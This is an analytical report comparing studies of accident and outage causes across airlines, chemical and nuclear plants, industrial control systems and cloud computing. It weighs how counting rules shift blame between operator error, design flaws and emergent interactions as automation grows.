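The NTSB counts any event in which aircraft operation causes a death, a serious injury or major damage. Baker and colleagues called these "mishaps", since many were not crashes. One experienced commercial pilot read all the reports and coded the circumstances, contributing factors and pilot errors. The team calculated rates per 10 million flights rather than per flying hour, because aircraft spend most of their hours at high altitude, where mishaps are uncommon.

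| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1988–92 | 1993–97 | 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pilot error | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Without pilot error | 19.8 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| All mishaps | 34.0 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Share with pilot error | 42% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

The rate of mishaps involving pilot error fell by 40%, with most of the improvement in judgment and teamwork. Mishaps involving poor decisions fell by 71%, and those involving poor decisions about weather fell even more. Mishaps involving poor interaction between crew members fell by 68%. There was no clear trend in mishaps involving carelessness, such as skipping a checklist item, or mishandling of the aircraft's motion, such as responding badly to a bounced landing.

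Baker and colleagues credit better training and technology, including cockpit displays that help pilots avoid bad weather. They can't say how much each contributed, because airlines adopted both over the same years. Still, the pattern is consistent with training and technology having removed some of the harder decisions, and it gives little support to the idea that automation was already weakening basic flying skill.

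The overall mishap rate, however, hardly changed. Mishaps involving stationary aircraft rose from 2.5 to 6.0 per 10 million flights. These included vehicles hitting parked aircraft, jet blast striking ramp workers and injuries during precautionary evacuations. Mishaps during pushback from the gate rose from none to 3.1. Together the two added 6.6 mishaps per 10 million flights, more than the whole increase in mishaps without pilot error.

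Mechanical failure played a part in 21% of mishaps over the 20 years, with no significant trend, so the causes didn't shift from pilots to machines. Baker and colleagues suspect that more mishaps involved ground staff and air traffic controllers, as traffic grew faster than airports did. Many of those people were also running part of the system when the accident happened. If operator error includes their mistakes, its share may have fallen much less than the pilots' share did.

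Ground mishaps don't explain the whole fall in the pilots' share, though. If we exclude mishaps involving stationary aircraft or pushback, and assume that pilots erred in about a tenth of them throughout (the 20-year average), pilot error's share of the remaining mishaps still falls from about 44% to about 31%. The rate of these remaining mishaps also fell, from 31.5 to 24.6 per 10 million flights, so flying itself became safer while the total stayed flat.

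Having a single coder makes the trend more believable, because the definitions couldn't drift between coders, and Baker and colleagues argue on this basis that the decline is probably real. But the coder worked from NTSB reports, and would have recorded fewer pilot errors if investigators had gradually become less inclined to write them down. The range of flights also changed in 1997, when many commuter flights came under the rules for larger airlines, although the team saw no change in pilot error rates then.

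These percentages are far below Boeing's. Baker's coder found pilot error in 42% of mishaps in the mid-1980s, while in Boeing's figures for US airlines the crew was the primary cause of 72% of hull losses over the decade. The counting rules can't explain the gap. Baker's coder recorded any pilot error, even when something else was the main cause, which should have raised Baker's percentage relative to Boeing's.

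The difference must come largely from the kinds of events counted. A quarter of Baker's mishaps involved clear-air turbulence, which can seriously injure a passenger without endangering the aircraft. Pilot error was present in 64% of mishaps during landing, but only 19% during cruise and 9% while the aircraft was stationary. Hull losses happen mostly in the phases when pilots have the most to do. Weener reported that two-thirds occurred during takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing, which together take up about six minutes of a 100-minute flight.

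So comparing Boeing's 70% with Baker's 25% doesn't show that pilot error collapsed. The decline within Baker's own data is much better evidence, though it applies only to pilots of US airlines up to 2002. A smaller study of 44 mishaps, which used a coding scheme called HFACS, found no improvement from 1990 to 1996, but seven years is a short time to detect one.

### Two analysts recount the reports

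Accident reports contain more than a database can hold, so another approach is to count every cause the reports mention. Johnson and Holloway did this in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, which covers 27 reports from 1996 to 2002 by Canada's Transportation Safety Board. They worked separately, then compared their results.

Both studies found that human error was the most common primary cause, at 56% in one and 75% in the other. Looking only at primary causes would suggest that company management hardly mattered, because it accounted for only about 1% of them, but it made up 27% of contributing factors. Regulation accounted for 3% of primary causes and 10% of contributing factors.

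The Canadian board lists causes and contributing factors together without saying which are which, so the analysts had to decide. They concluded that they had been predisposed to see human error as the more obvious cause. The contrast between 1% and 27% therefore partly reflects the judgement of two experienced safety researchers, and it suggests how easily a coder could classify organisational causes as contributing factors.

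The analysts also disagreed about the number of contributing factors. One found 35 in the 27 reports, while the other found 71. In a few cases from 1998, one recorded flaws in the aircraft's design where the other recorded the management failures behind the design. Either label is defensible, but the choice determines whether a case counts as a design flaw, the category that matters most for judging automation.

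They also found no trend away from blaming operators. All the reports in which they identified managerial or regulatory failures predate 1999. With 27 reports, some listing many failures, this could easily be chance, but it's certainly not evidence that investigators were looking further up the organisation each year.

Holloway and Johnson found a different distribution of causes in the NTSB's major reports. In 30 aviation reports that the board adopted between 1996 and 2004, individuals accounted for 42% or 43% of the causes cited, depending on the analyst. Organisations (companies and regulators) accounted for 44% or 47%, and equipment, which included design and manufacturing, for 12% or 15%.

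The percentages from the same reports are much higher if one counts accidents instead of causes. At least one individual error appeared in 70% or 73% of the reports, an organisational cause in 63%, and an equipment cause in about a third. It is therefore accurate to say both that human error was involved in nearly three-quarters of these 30 accidents and that it made up well under half of their causes.

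The aviation figures in that study don't separate primary causes from contributing ones, but its 21 highway reports do, using the NTSB's own distinction. Organisations accounted for 34% or 39% of primary causes and 51% or 48% of contributing factors. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Canadian recount, which supports the suspicion that the analysts' own judgment had exaggerated the Canadian gap. The difference was sharper for design, which accounted for 2% or 8% of primary causes but 27% or 33% of contributing factors. Many of these design factors, such as missing seat restraints, made a crash worse but didn't cause it.

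Holloway and Johnson conclude that people should be sceptical of claims that replacing human operators would greatly reduce accidents. As in Reason's model, the failings of companies and regulators would remain. The counts alone can't show how many accidents automation would prevent, because several causes may all have been necessary for the same accident, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. But they are a good reason not to assume that automation would eliminate 70% of accidents just because pilots appear in 70% of reports.

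### Automated cockpits and accident rates

A different test is to compare aircraft with more and less automation. Airbus divides commercial jets into four generations by technology. In the fourth, called fly-by-wire, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces. The computers also provide "flight envelope protection", which stops the aircraft from exceeding safe limits.

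| Generation | First in service | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early automatic flight systems | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

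The rates for generations 3 and 4 are averages over the ten years to 2025. The rates for generations 1 and 2 are the last that Airbus gives, from when each was still making more than a million flights a year. Comparing generation 1 with generation 4 therefore mixes the effect of the aircraft with decades of progress in training, airports and air traffic control. Generations 3 and 4 can be compared over the same decade, in which generation 4 had less than a third of generation 3's fatal accident rate.

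Loss of control in flight has been the largest category of fatal accidents over the last 20 years. Its fatal accident rate is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Envelope protection should prevent this kind of accident, so it is a plausible cause of the difference.

That percentage comes from averages over each generation's whole history, and generation 3's starts eight years earlier. But the difference persisted in the last decade, when generation 4 had no fatal accidents from loss of control and generation 3 had about 0.06 per million flights.

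Airbus compiled these figures and has an interest in them, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The figures also depend on its grouping, which puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, although that aircraft is much newer than most of the others there. Airbus and Boeing both leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust, killing 260 people, because investigators hadn't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

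The two groups differ in more than automation. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. In one, a regional jet collided with a military helicopter. The other two involved cargo aircraft aged 32 and 34. One veered off the runway and hit a ground vehicle, and the other lost an engine from its wing. Envelope protection seems unlikely to have prevented any of these accidents. Part of the older generation's higher rate must reflect the aircraft's age, the kind of work they do and bad luck.

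So I put more weight on the loss-of-control comparison than on the overall one, but even those rates can't show how the mix of causes has changed. Airbus' categories describe how an accident unfolded and don't divide its causes between pilot and designer. Only 5% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 are classed as system or component failure, but an accident classed as loss of control may also have begun with a confusing display or a poorly designed warning.

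Accident rates also omit what happens on flights that end safely. In 2013 a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry published a study of how crews use automated flight systems. It found that pilots still misunderstood what the automation was set to do, a problem called mode confusion. It also found that pilots regularly deal with malfunctions and other hazards before these can cause an accident.

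Earlier writers had noticed the same gap in the records, which cover crews' failures better than their successes. Humphreys and colleagues believed that often only the pilots' excellent technique had prevented an accident after a mechanic's mistake. Weener examined 67 accidents in which crews had abandoned a takeoff and found that about two-thirds of the decisions to stop or go had been wrong. He added that much less was known about the decisions that had turned out well. Crews face a stop-or-go decision at high speed about once in 300,000 departures, so a long-haul crew making eight flights a month could expect one every 3,000 years.

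This is the kind of rare, difficult task that Bainbridge expected automation to leave for people. Without a count of how often crews succeed at it, nobody can tell how many accidents a pilotless version of the same aircraft would have. Some of the faults that crews now catch would cause crashes, and investigators would record those crashes as machine failures.

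## Chemical, nuclear and rail accidents: how often design is the root

Boeing listed one primary cause per accident, usually the crew. Researchers who study refineries, chemical plants and reactors have more often reviewed finished investigation reports and recorded every cause they found. By that count, design faults contribute to most major accidents, although the share depends heavily on what the researchers classify as a design fault.

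### A dataset of 238 major accidents

In *Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, Moura, Beer and colleagues coded 238 accidents from around the world, from the early 1950s to 2013. Each involved a major emission, fire, explosion or crash, and 67 killed a total of 1,539 people. Nearly two-thirds happened in the oil, gas and chemical industries. Another 23 were nuclear, 16 happened in construction and 13 in aviation. Rail has no category of its own.

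The team worked from reports by regulators, insurers and official inquiries. For each accident they marked 53 possible factors as present or absent. They adapted the list from CREAM, a method for analysing human error that sorts factors into three groups. "Man" covers wrong actions, mostly by front-line operators, and the misreadings, bad plans or fatigue behind them. "Technology" covers equipment, written procedures and the information on displays and controls. "Organisation" covers design, as well as maintenance, training, quality control and the way managers allocate tasks.

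One case is a refinery explosion. An operator wanted to close a valve so that workers could remove a pump for repair. He turned the valve's wrench until it stood at right angles to the pipe, which normally means closed. But the wrench had a square collar that fitted in any position, and someone had installed it in an unusual one, so the valve was open. A mechanic who came to double-check looked only at the wrench and locked the valve as it was. The operator then noticed that an indicator on the valve showed it was open, but he went to fetch his tools anyway. When a little flammable material escaped from an unbolted line and then stopped, he assumed the pump had lost its pressure, but scale had clogged the line. The explosions injured six people and stopped production for about six months.

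A database that lists one primary cause per accident would probably classify this accident as operator error. Moura and colleagues recorded ten factors. Six were human, including the overlooked indicator and the mistaken belief about the wrench. One was technological, the ambiguous position of the wrench. Three were organisational: poor maintenance, poor quality control and a design failure. The valve originally had a gear-operated control, and whoever replaced it with a wrench had not dealt with the possible mismatch between wrench and indicator.

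Of all 238 accidents, 57% had at least one human factor, 82% had a technological factor and 95% had an organisational factor. These shares add up to about 235% because the average accident had factors from more than two groups. Only 29 accidents (12%) had factors from a single group, and only two of those had human factors alone. The table gives some of the individual factors.

| Factor | Group | Share of accidents |
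|---|---|---|
| Design failure | Organisation | 66% |
| Inadequate quality control | Organisation | 61% |
| Inadequate task allocation | Organisation | 60% |
| Equipment failure | Technology | 55% |
| Wrong action by a person | Man | 55% |
| Insufficient skills or knowledge | Organisation | 54% |
| Inadequate procedure | Technology | 44% |
| Maintenance failure | Organisation | 35% |
| Management problem | Organisation | 9% |
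| Software fault | Technology | 3% |

Design failure is the most common factor behind the 95% for organisation. The coders marked "management problem" in only 9% of accidents, so the 95% does not measure how often managers were at fault. If the coders had filed design under technology, the same marks would have produced a higher figure for technology and perhaps a lower one for organisation.

The figures also provide a baseline for judging automation. Software was a recorded factor in only six of these accidents, yet design failure was present in two-thirds of them. Finding design flaws in two-thirds of serious accidents with autonomous machines would therefore not by itself show that autonomy has changed the mix of causes.

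### Which factors occur together

All three groups were present in 113 accidents (47%). Moura and colleagues think overlaps like this confirm that a major accident in a high-technology system requires a complex interaction of several failures.

However, factors that are each very common will often coincide by chance. If the three groups were unrelated, all of them would be present in about 45% of accidents (57% × 82% × 95%), which is close to the observed figure. Technology and organisation occur together in 79% of accidents, the same share expected by chance. So these overlaps are weak evidence that one kind of failure sets off another.

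The choice of accidents also favours multiple causes. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so a single failure usually causes only a minor incident, which a collection of disasters would leave out. The accidents included are mostly ones in which several things went wrong. They aren't necessarily system accidents in Perrow's sense, because marking causes as "present" doesn't record whether anyone could have anticipated the combination.

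The evidence is better for a link between design and operators' mistakes. Moura and colleagues found a design failure alongside 73% of wrong actions. Among accidents without a wrong action, the share was roughly 57%, calculated from their totals. They conclude that design failures can deeply influence human behaviour, and the refinery's wrench is a good example. But a thorough investigation is more likely to uncover both an operator's mistake and a design fault, so some of the gap may come from differences in thoroughness.

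### When a repair counts as proof of a design error

*Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012) found design errors even more often. Of the 284 accidents it examined, all involving piping, reactors, tanks or other main equipment, 224 (79%) involved at least one design error, and there were 526 errors in total. The most common were poor layout (such as a pipe with a dead end), failure to consider how chemicals might react with each other or with contaminants, and badly chosen process conditions (such as too high a temperature).

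Kidam and Hurme estimate that engineers made 59% of these errors while designing the process and another 32% during detailed engineering. Only 4% came from modifications to plants already in operation. They assigned each type of error to the phase in which engineers normally make the final decision about it, so the percentages are not based on evidence about when each mistake happened.

Kidam and Hurme arrived at the 79% by counting a design error whenever the accident report recommended changing the process or its operating procedures. Taylor (1974) had used a similar rule in *Design errors in nuclear power plant*. He considered calling every failure a design error, but designers have to accept some failures because preventing all of them would cost too much. He also considered comparing the design with its specification, but specifications are rarely complete. He decided that a design error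 had occurred if experience showed that a different design would be preferable. In practice, he counted one whenever a plant modified its equipment after a failure.

This rule misses some bad designs because, as Taylor warned, plants often repair a broken part or replace it with an identical one without finding out why it failed. It can also count a reasonable design as bad if the plant adds a safeguard after an operator's mistake. About 41% of the changes that Kidam and Hurme counted involved no new hardware, including different settings, better documentation and revised manuals.

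Under this rule, some emergent interactions also count as design errors. In one of Taylor's cases, a flexible connection on an air compressor broke and hit the compressor's temperature switch, which shut the machine down. A second compressor started automatically but could not keep up with the loss of air. Afterwards the plant began a study to redesign the piping. Taylor classed the case as a design error, although he thought it unreasonable to expect a designer to anticipate such interactions. Moura's list of 53 factors has no entry for interactions either, so neither method can show how common they are.

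### The claim that 60% of accidents begin in design

In a 2007 study, Kinnersley and Roelen used data from aviation, rail and nuclear power to test a claim that 60% of accidents have root causes in design. Kidam and Hurme cite that study and two by other researchers as evidence that errors at the design stage cause about 50% to 90% of accidents and incidents in many areas of engineering. That range includes 60%, but it is so wide that the studies almost certainly measured different things.

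In Kidam and Hurme's comparison of industrial studies, design's share depends heavily on the method of counting. On average, design was the primary cause of 56% of accidents and contributed to 73%, but it made up only about 25% of all contributing factors. An older review put the average at 25% of accidents. Kidam and Hurme think their own figure of 79% is higher than similar results partly because they examined each case in more detail and partly because they selected accidents that involved equipment.

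Aviation has a similar disagreement. According to Defense Daily's *Study*, researchers at Eurocontrol, the European air navigation agency, traced the root cause of more than half of accidents to design deficiencies. Boeing had examined 230 accidents and concluded that better design would be an appropriate way to prevent only 20% of them. Eurocontrol's figure is about causes and Boeing's is about remedies, which can differ because an airline may find it easier to deal with a design fault through training. Boeing also sells aircraft, which gives it a reason to prefer remedies other than redesign.

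The Eurocontrol result needn't contradict the belief that pilot error is the main cause of accidents, although Defense Daily presents it that way. A design deficiency may have created the situation that the crew then failed to handle, so the same accident can count towards both the Eurocontrol figure and Boeing's 70% figure for crews.

### Control systems by phase of life

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Out of control* (2003), a booklet about industrial control systems, which run machinery and processes automatically. It classifies 34 incidents by the phase in which the primary cause of each arose. The percentages below are from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

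| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification describes what a system must do, including how it should respond when something goes wrong. If the specification omits a hazard, engineers can follow it exactly and still build a dangerous system, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

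FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control-system failures are built in before operation begins. Specification and design together account for 59%, the same figure Kidam and Hurme give for HSE's study, and installation brings the total to 65%. The seven incidents caused by later changes are harder to classify because the faults did not exist when the system first ran but were present before the operation that ended in an accident. Counting them as design flaws would raise the total to 85% and leave only the five incidents from operation and maintenance.

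Of these studies, this one bears most directly on automation, because a control system does work that an operator would otherwise do. It supports Bainbridge's point that designers' errors can be a major source of problems. But it covers only 34 incidents, so each one changes the result by about three percentage points. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness of technical causes, using incidents with obvious, preventable defects, so its selection probably favours faults in specification and design.

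The incidents are also old. HSE left its analysis unchanged from the first edition of 1995. It considered the findings still valid despite substantial advances in control technology, but later studies of computer outages are a better guide to modern software.

### Why disasters are an unusual sample

Design seems to matter less in more ordinary accidents. Safe Work Australia, the national workplace safety agency, examined 639 deaths at work between 2006 and 2011 that involved machinery, plant or powered tools. It had enough information to judge the role of design in 523 of them. Unsafe design definitely caused or clearly contributed to 12% of those 523 deaths, possibly played a part in 24%, and had no connection with the remaining 64%.

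Even if every case possibly related to design was in fact related to it, the total would be 36%, about half the share Moura and colleagues found in major accidents. Part of the difference may be real, because a refinery has far more design decisions to get wrong than a power tool. The Australian agency also used a stricter test. It classed a death as only "possibly" related to design if existing safety technology might have prevented it, whereas under Kidam and Hurme's rule a recommendation to install that technology could be enough to count as a design error.

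Major accidents also receive longer investigations, which tend to find more causes. Kidam and Hurme cite a chemical safety expert who found most accident reports incomplete or poorly written. They chose their database partly because its reports often included plant layouts and process diagrams, without which they could not have identified many design errors. A sample chosen for good documentation will probably contain more known design errors than a typical set of accidents.

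None of these studies compares plants that had accidents with similar plants that did not. Kidam and Hurme cite an estimate that safety reviews remove 80% to 95% of design errors, and they note that only a small percentage of safety-related errors ever cause an accident. Many plants must therefore run for years with design errors. Suppose inspectors found a serious design error at 66% of the plants that had major accidents. Design errors would explain little about which plants had accidents if equally thorough inspections found one at 60% of the other plants, but a great deal if they found one at only 10%.

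The samples are also weak evidence of change over time. Moura and colleagues combined accidents from six decades and reported counts rather than rates. Kidam and Hurme cite one comparison between periods, in which technical design errors caused 35% of nuclear accidents in the 1970s and 46% in the 1980s, and errors in procedures caused another 10% and 15%. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they describe almost the same percentages as shares of contributing factors, not of accidents. Either way, a rising share doesn't show that designs got worse.

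## Computer outages and software failures: what post-mortem studies found

When a computer service goes down, its engineers often write a post-mortem, a report on what happened and why. Researchers have counted the causes in such records since the 1980s, and over that time software has taken over much of the work of running computers. The records are patchier than aviation's. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that public bodies such as the NTSB evaluate the reliability of cars, while cloud services (computing that customers use over the internet) have no standard evaluation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies whose systems failed.

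In these studies, the share of failures attributed to human error fell from 42% in 1985 to 4% in 2016. Most of that fall probably comes from changes in what the researchers counted and how they labelled it.

### Tandem's computers, 1985 and 1990

Jim Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines. When a part failed, a duplicate took over. Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) was for a very long time the only study of reliability in working computer systems, according to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017).

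Over seven months, customers reported 166 failures from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. About a third came from new products whose bugs Tandem was still fixing. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, and classified the remaining 107 by cause. His percentages for the causes add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between failures, per system |
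|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | not given |

Operators' actions made up only 9 of the 42 points for "administration", which later writers often treat as another word for human error, as Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025) does. Maintenance made up 25 points, and configuration, meaning the choice of a matching set of software and hardware, made up 8. Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while someone was maintaining the system or adding to it. Sometimes the person had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module, but the evidence was usually circumstantial, so some of those 25 points may belong to faulty software or hardware that happened to fail during the work.

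Gray's figures may, however, undercount operator errors. He estimated that he had heard about only half of all failures, but nearly all of those that Tandem had caused. He suspected that operators who had brought down a system were less likely to report it.

Gray also compared Tandem's machines with conventional ones. Hardware, software and operations each went more than 500 times longer between failures on Tandem's machines, but each caused about the same share of failures as on conventional ones. The shares alone therefore don't show how much more reliable Tandem's machines were.

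His top recommendation was to reduce administrative mistakes by building systems that configure themselves and need as little as possible from operators. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that such automation leaves people with the hardest tasks.

Gray's second study, *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (1990), attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to system operations. He called this a dramatic shift from 1985. However, the apparent fall in the operators' share, from 42% to 15%, may be an illusion. The 15% seems to leave out maintenance, which he discusses separately, so it should be compared with the 9% for operations in 1985, or with 17% if it includes configuration.

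The rise in software's share is more believable, because both studies covered the same manufacturer's systems. Gray found that hardware and its maintenance had become clearly more reliable, which would raise software's share even if software failed no more often. But this can't explain the whole rise, because removing every hardware and maintenance failure from the 1985 figures would raise software's share from 25% to only about 42%. Either software failed more often, or other failures also became rarer, or Gray counted differently. For example, the 1985 percentages omit the new products with recurring bugs, and including such products in 1990 would have raised software's share.

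### Telephone outages, by number and by harm

From 1992, US telephone companies had to report every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers to the federal regulator. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, analysed the first two years of reports. He counted outages by cause and added up "customer minutes", the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage. The percentages below are calculated from his totals.

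| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25% | 14% |
| Errors by other people | 73 | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 18% | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 15% | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 18% |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 1% |

By this count, human error caused about half of the outages. But 64 of the 73 errors by people other than company staff were cut cables, and a builder who digs through a cable is not a network operator. Operator error, as defined in this report, accounts for at most the 25% of outages attributed to company staff.

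Overloads caused few outages but 44% of the customer minutes. An overload happens when more people try to call than the network was built to handle. Telephone companies could prevent most overloads by building more capacity, but they had settled on a level of service that customers would accept for the price. Calling that a design flaw would be odd, since the designers made the trade-off deliberately. The 44% is also somewhat inflated because it includes everyone served by an overloaded facility, even people who weren't trying to make a call and people whose calls continued normally.

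Software failures caused only 2% of the customer minutes, although a single switch could contain several million lines of code. About half of a switch's software was there to detect and correct errors. That software had faults too, since 31 of the 44 software failures happened while a system was recovering from another problem. Operators monitored the switches around the clock and ended many failures in under an hour, often just by restarting a switch. Staff caused 77 outages but also helped to keep many others short, which a table of causes doesn't show.

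The number of outages counted also depends on the reporting threshold. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked telephone companies about outages in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. It counted over 1,000, compared with Kuhn's 303 in a slightly later two-year period. Much of this large apparent fall may be due to Kuhn's higher threshold.

### Internet services: failures that redundancy hides

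In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson analysed 138 user-visible failures at three large, unnamed internet services. At two of the services, operator error was the largest cause, and the percentages were "strikingly similar" to Gray's 42% for administration and 25% for software. At the third, network problems caused 76% of the failures. That service had simpler, better-tested software, and its staff made fewer day-to-day changes.

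Most of the operator errors were misconfigurations, and they usually happened while someone was changing the system, for example by installing new software.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also looked at component failures, counting operators as components. Most of these failures never reached users. Hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors among them, but the services had spare machines that took over from broken ones. The spares didn't help with operator errors that affected a file the whole service relied on, which was often the case.

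Suppose a service has 90 machine faults and 10 operator errors in a year. Spare machines prevent 95% of the machine faults from affecting users, but only half of the operator errors. That leaves 4.5 outages from machine faults and 5 from operator errors, so operator errors are 10% of the initial problems but cause 53% of the outages. Automatic recovery can therefore raise the share of outages caused by operator error even when operators make no more errors than before.

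The study also shows that the cause assigned to a failure can depend on the rule for choosing it. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component that went wrong, whereas they say Gray used the last. In one of their cases, an upgrade to a mail program changed the format of its queries to a database of usernames. The queries failed, and the program kept repeating them until the database was overloaded, which brought down every service that used it. The first rule attributes this outage to the mail program, and the second to the database or a service that depended on it. An analyst could also classify the outage as an emergent interaction, because it depended on how the new program and the unchanged database worked together. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the choice of rule made little difference to their totals, since almost all the failures they studied involved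 only one or two steps.

The researchers had hoped to get their figures by querying the companies' databases, but operators had often filled in the forms wrongly. For instance, the root-cause field could contradict the operator's own account of events. The researchers therefore read the operators' accounts instead.

Some failures were hard to classify. One company lost its record of past problems during the study. Its tape backup had not worked for a year and a half, which seemed tolerable because a second machine held a copy. Then the disc with the original failed, and that same evening an operator who didn't know this wiped the second machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues classed both the neglected backup and the wiping as operator errors, "but arguably understandable ones". An alert about the failed disc might have prevented the loss, so another researcher could reasonably blame the design.

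Other records from the period don't support an industry-wide shift from operators to software as the main cause of failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite a study of VAX computers, made by another manufacturer, in which system management caused slightly more than half of failures in 1993 and software about 20%. This is almost the reverse of Gray's result for 1990.

### How human error fell to 4%

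Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected news stories and public post-mortems about 32 services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud. They found 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015, of which 355 had no reported cause. They labelled each of the other 242 with one or more causes. The most common were upgrades (16% of the labels), network failures (15%) and bugs (15%), followed by configuration (10%) and traffic load (9%). Human error made up only 4%, which they described as in one way positive, since the rates had been much higher 15 years before.

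However, they used the human label only when a report gave concrete evidence of a person's mistake. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", they recorded only configuration, because either a bug or an operator might have caused it. Oppenheimer and colleagues counted operators' misconfigurations as operator errors, and Gray attributed failures during maintenance to administration.

The published totals allow a rough recount under rules closer to the older ones. Of the 242 outages with a known cause, 14 (6%) were labelled "human". Adding every outage labelled as a configuration problem brings the total to 39 (16%). Adding those labelled as upgrades, and allowing for overlaps, brings it to between 82 and 86, or about 35%, which is not far below Gray's 42%. This figure overstates the share of outages caused by people's mistakes, since bugs caused some of the failed upgrades and corrupted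 some of the configurations, but Gray's figure has a similar problem.

| Study | Failures counted | Share attributed to people | Share attributed to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray (1985) | 107 failures of Tandem systems | 42% "administration" | 25% |
| Gray (1990) | Outages that customers reported to Tandem | 15% "operations" | 62% |
| Kuhn | 303 large telephone outages | 25% company staff, 24% others | 15% |
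| Oppenheimer and colleagues | 138 failures at three internet services | Largest cause at two of the three | Close to Gray's 25% at the same two |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 publicly reported cloud outages with a known cause | 4% of labels | 15% "bugs", 16% "upgrades" |

The studies' samples differ as much as their labels do. Gray and Oppenheimer used reports written for engineers, while Gunawi used public reports from companies and journalists about outages large enough to make the news. In the table, only Gray's two studies cover similar systems, and the main changes between them are a fall in hardware and maintenance failures and a rise in software's share. The fall in human error to 4% is weak evidence that operators had become less important.

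Automation may have moved some errors from one category to another. Gunawi and colleagues write that as automation reduces human errors, "errors are now shifted into the automation process". In one of their examples, a faulty upgrade script at Dropbox reinstalled machines that were in use and held live data. This counts as a design flaw because the mistake was in the script before anyone ran it, though it would have been operator error if someone had typed the same commands by hand. *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust*, a conference paper from the 1990s, had already argued that automating the operator's job is "not necessarily a solution". It mentions an operator who cut off access to roughly a million websites in July 1997 by installing a corrupted database of internet addresses.

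This shift is plausible, but Gunawi and colleagues support it only with examples. They apply the label "human" between zero and four times a year, with no clear trend.

### One outage under every label

An outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2014 received four of Gunawi's labels: upgrade, configuration, human and bugs. Microsoft had tested a change on its servers for "table" storage. An operator then enabled it on the servers for another kind of storage, "blob" storage, without following the upgrade procedure. The change went out across the entire infrastructure and exposed a bug in the blob servers. Large numbers of virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) then restarted automatically at the same time. They overloaded the storage that held the files they needed to start, so their requests timed out.

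A coder looking for the first mistake during the upgrade would choose operator error. A coder asking why a wrong setting could do so much damage would choose a design flaw, either the bug or a deployment system that let one person change everything at once. The restarts look more like an emergent interaction, because restarting a stopped machine is normally the right response and caused trouble here only because so many machines restarted together.

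Microsoft could train its operators to address the operator error, fix the bug to address the design flaw, or make machines restart in small groups to address the emergent interaction. Only restarting in small groups would also help after an unrelated fault, such as a power cut, that stopped many machines at once.

### Failures between systems

The older studies had no category for cases in which two systems each worked correctly but failed because of how they interacted. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) calls these cross-system interaction failures. The term covers only cases in which each system meets its own specification, so examining either one alone would reveal no bug. This is close to this report's definition of emergent interaction.

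In one example, engineers at Google removed a monitor from service, and it began to report that the user accounts system was using zero resources. Another system, which set quotas, treated the zero as a forecast of the accounts system's needs and cut its quota. The accounts system failed, and so did services that depended on it, including YouTube and Gmail.

Tang and colleagues examined 55 incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and judged that 11 of them (20%) were failures of this kind. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, and eight of the 11 spread to other services. The reports often gave few technical details, so the classification relied on the researchers' judgement. Cloud companies also tend to publish reports only on their worst incidents, so the 20% doesn't apply to ordinary outages.

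For more detail, the team collected 120 cases from the public lists of reported problems for seven widely used open-source programs. In one case, a data-processing program called Flink requested computing space from another program, YARN, every half second. Flink's design assumed that YARN would respond within that time, but YARN took longer when Flink needed a lot of space. Flink then repeated the unanswered requests and added new ones, until it had made more than 4,000 and overloaded YARN.

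Programmers fixed 42% of the open-source cases by adding a check or improving error handling, usually without changing the interaction that had caused the failure. A researcher who sees only the fix may conclude that one program had a bug and record a design flaw. Classifying these cases by their fixes would therefore undercount interactions, although the method works well when engineers change the real cause.

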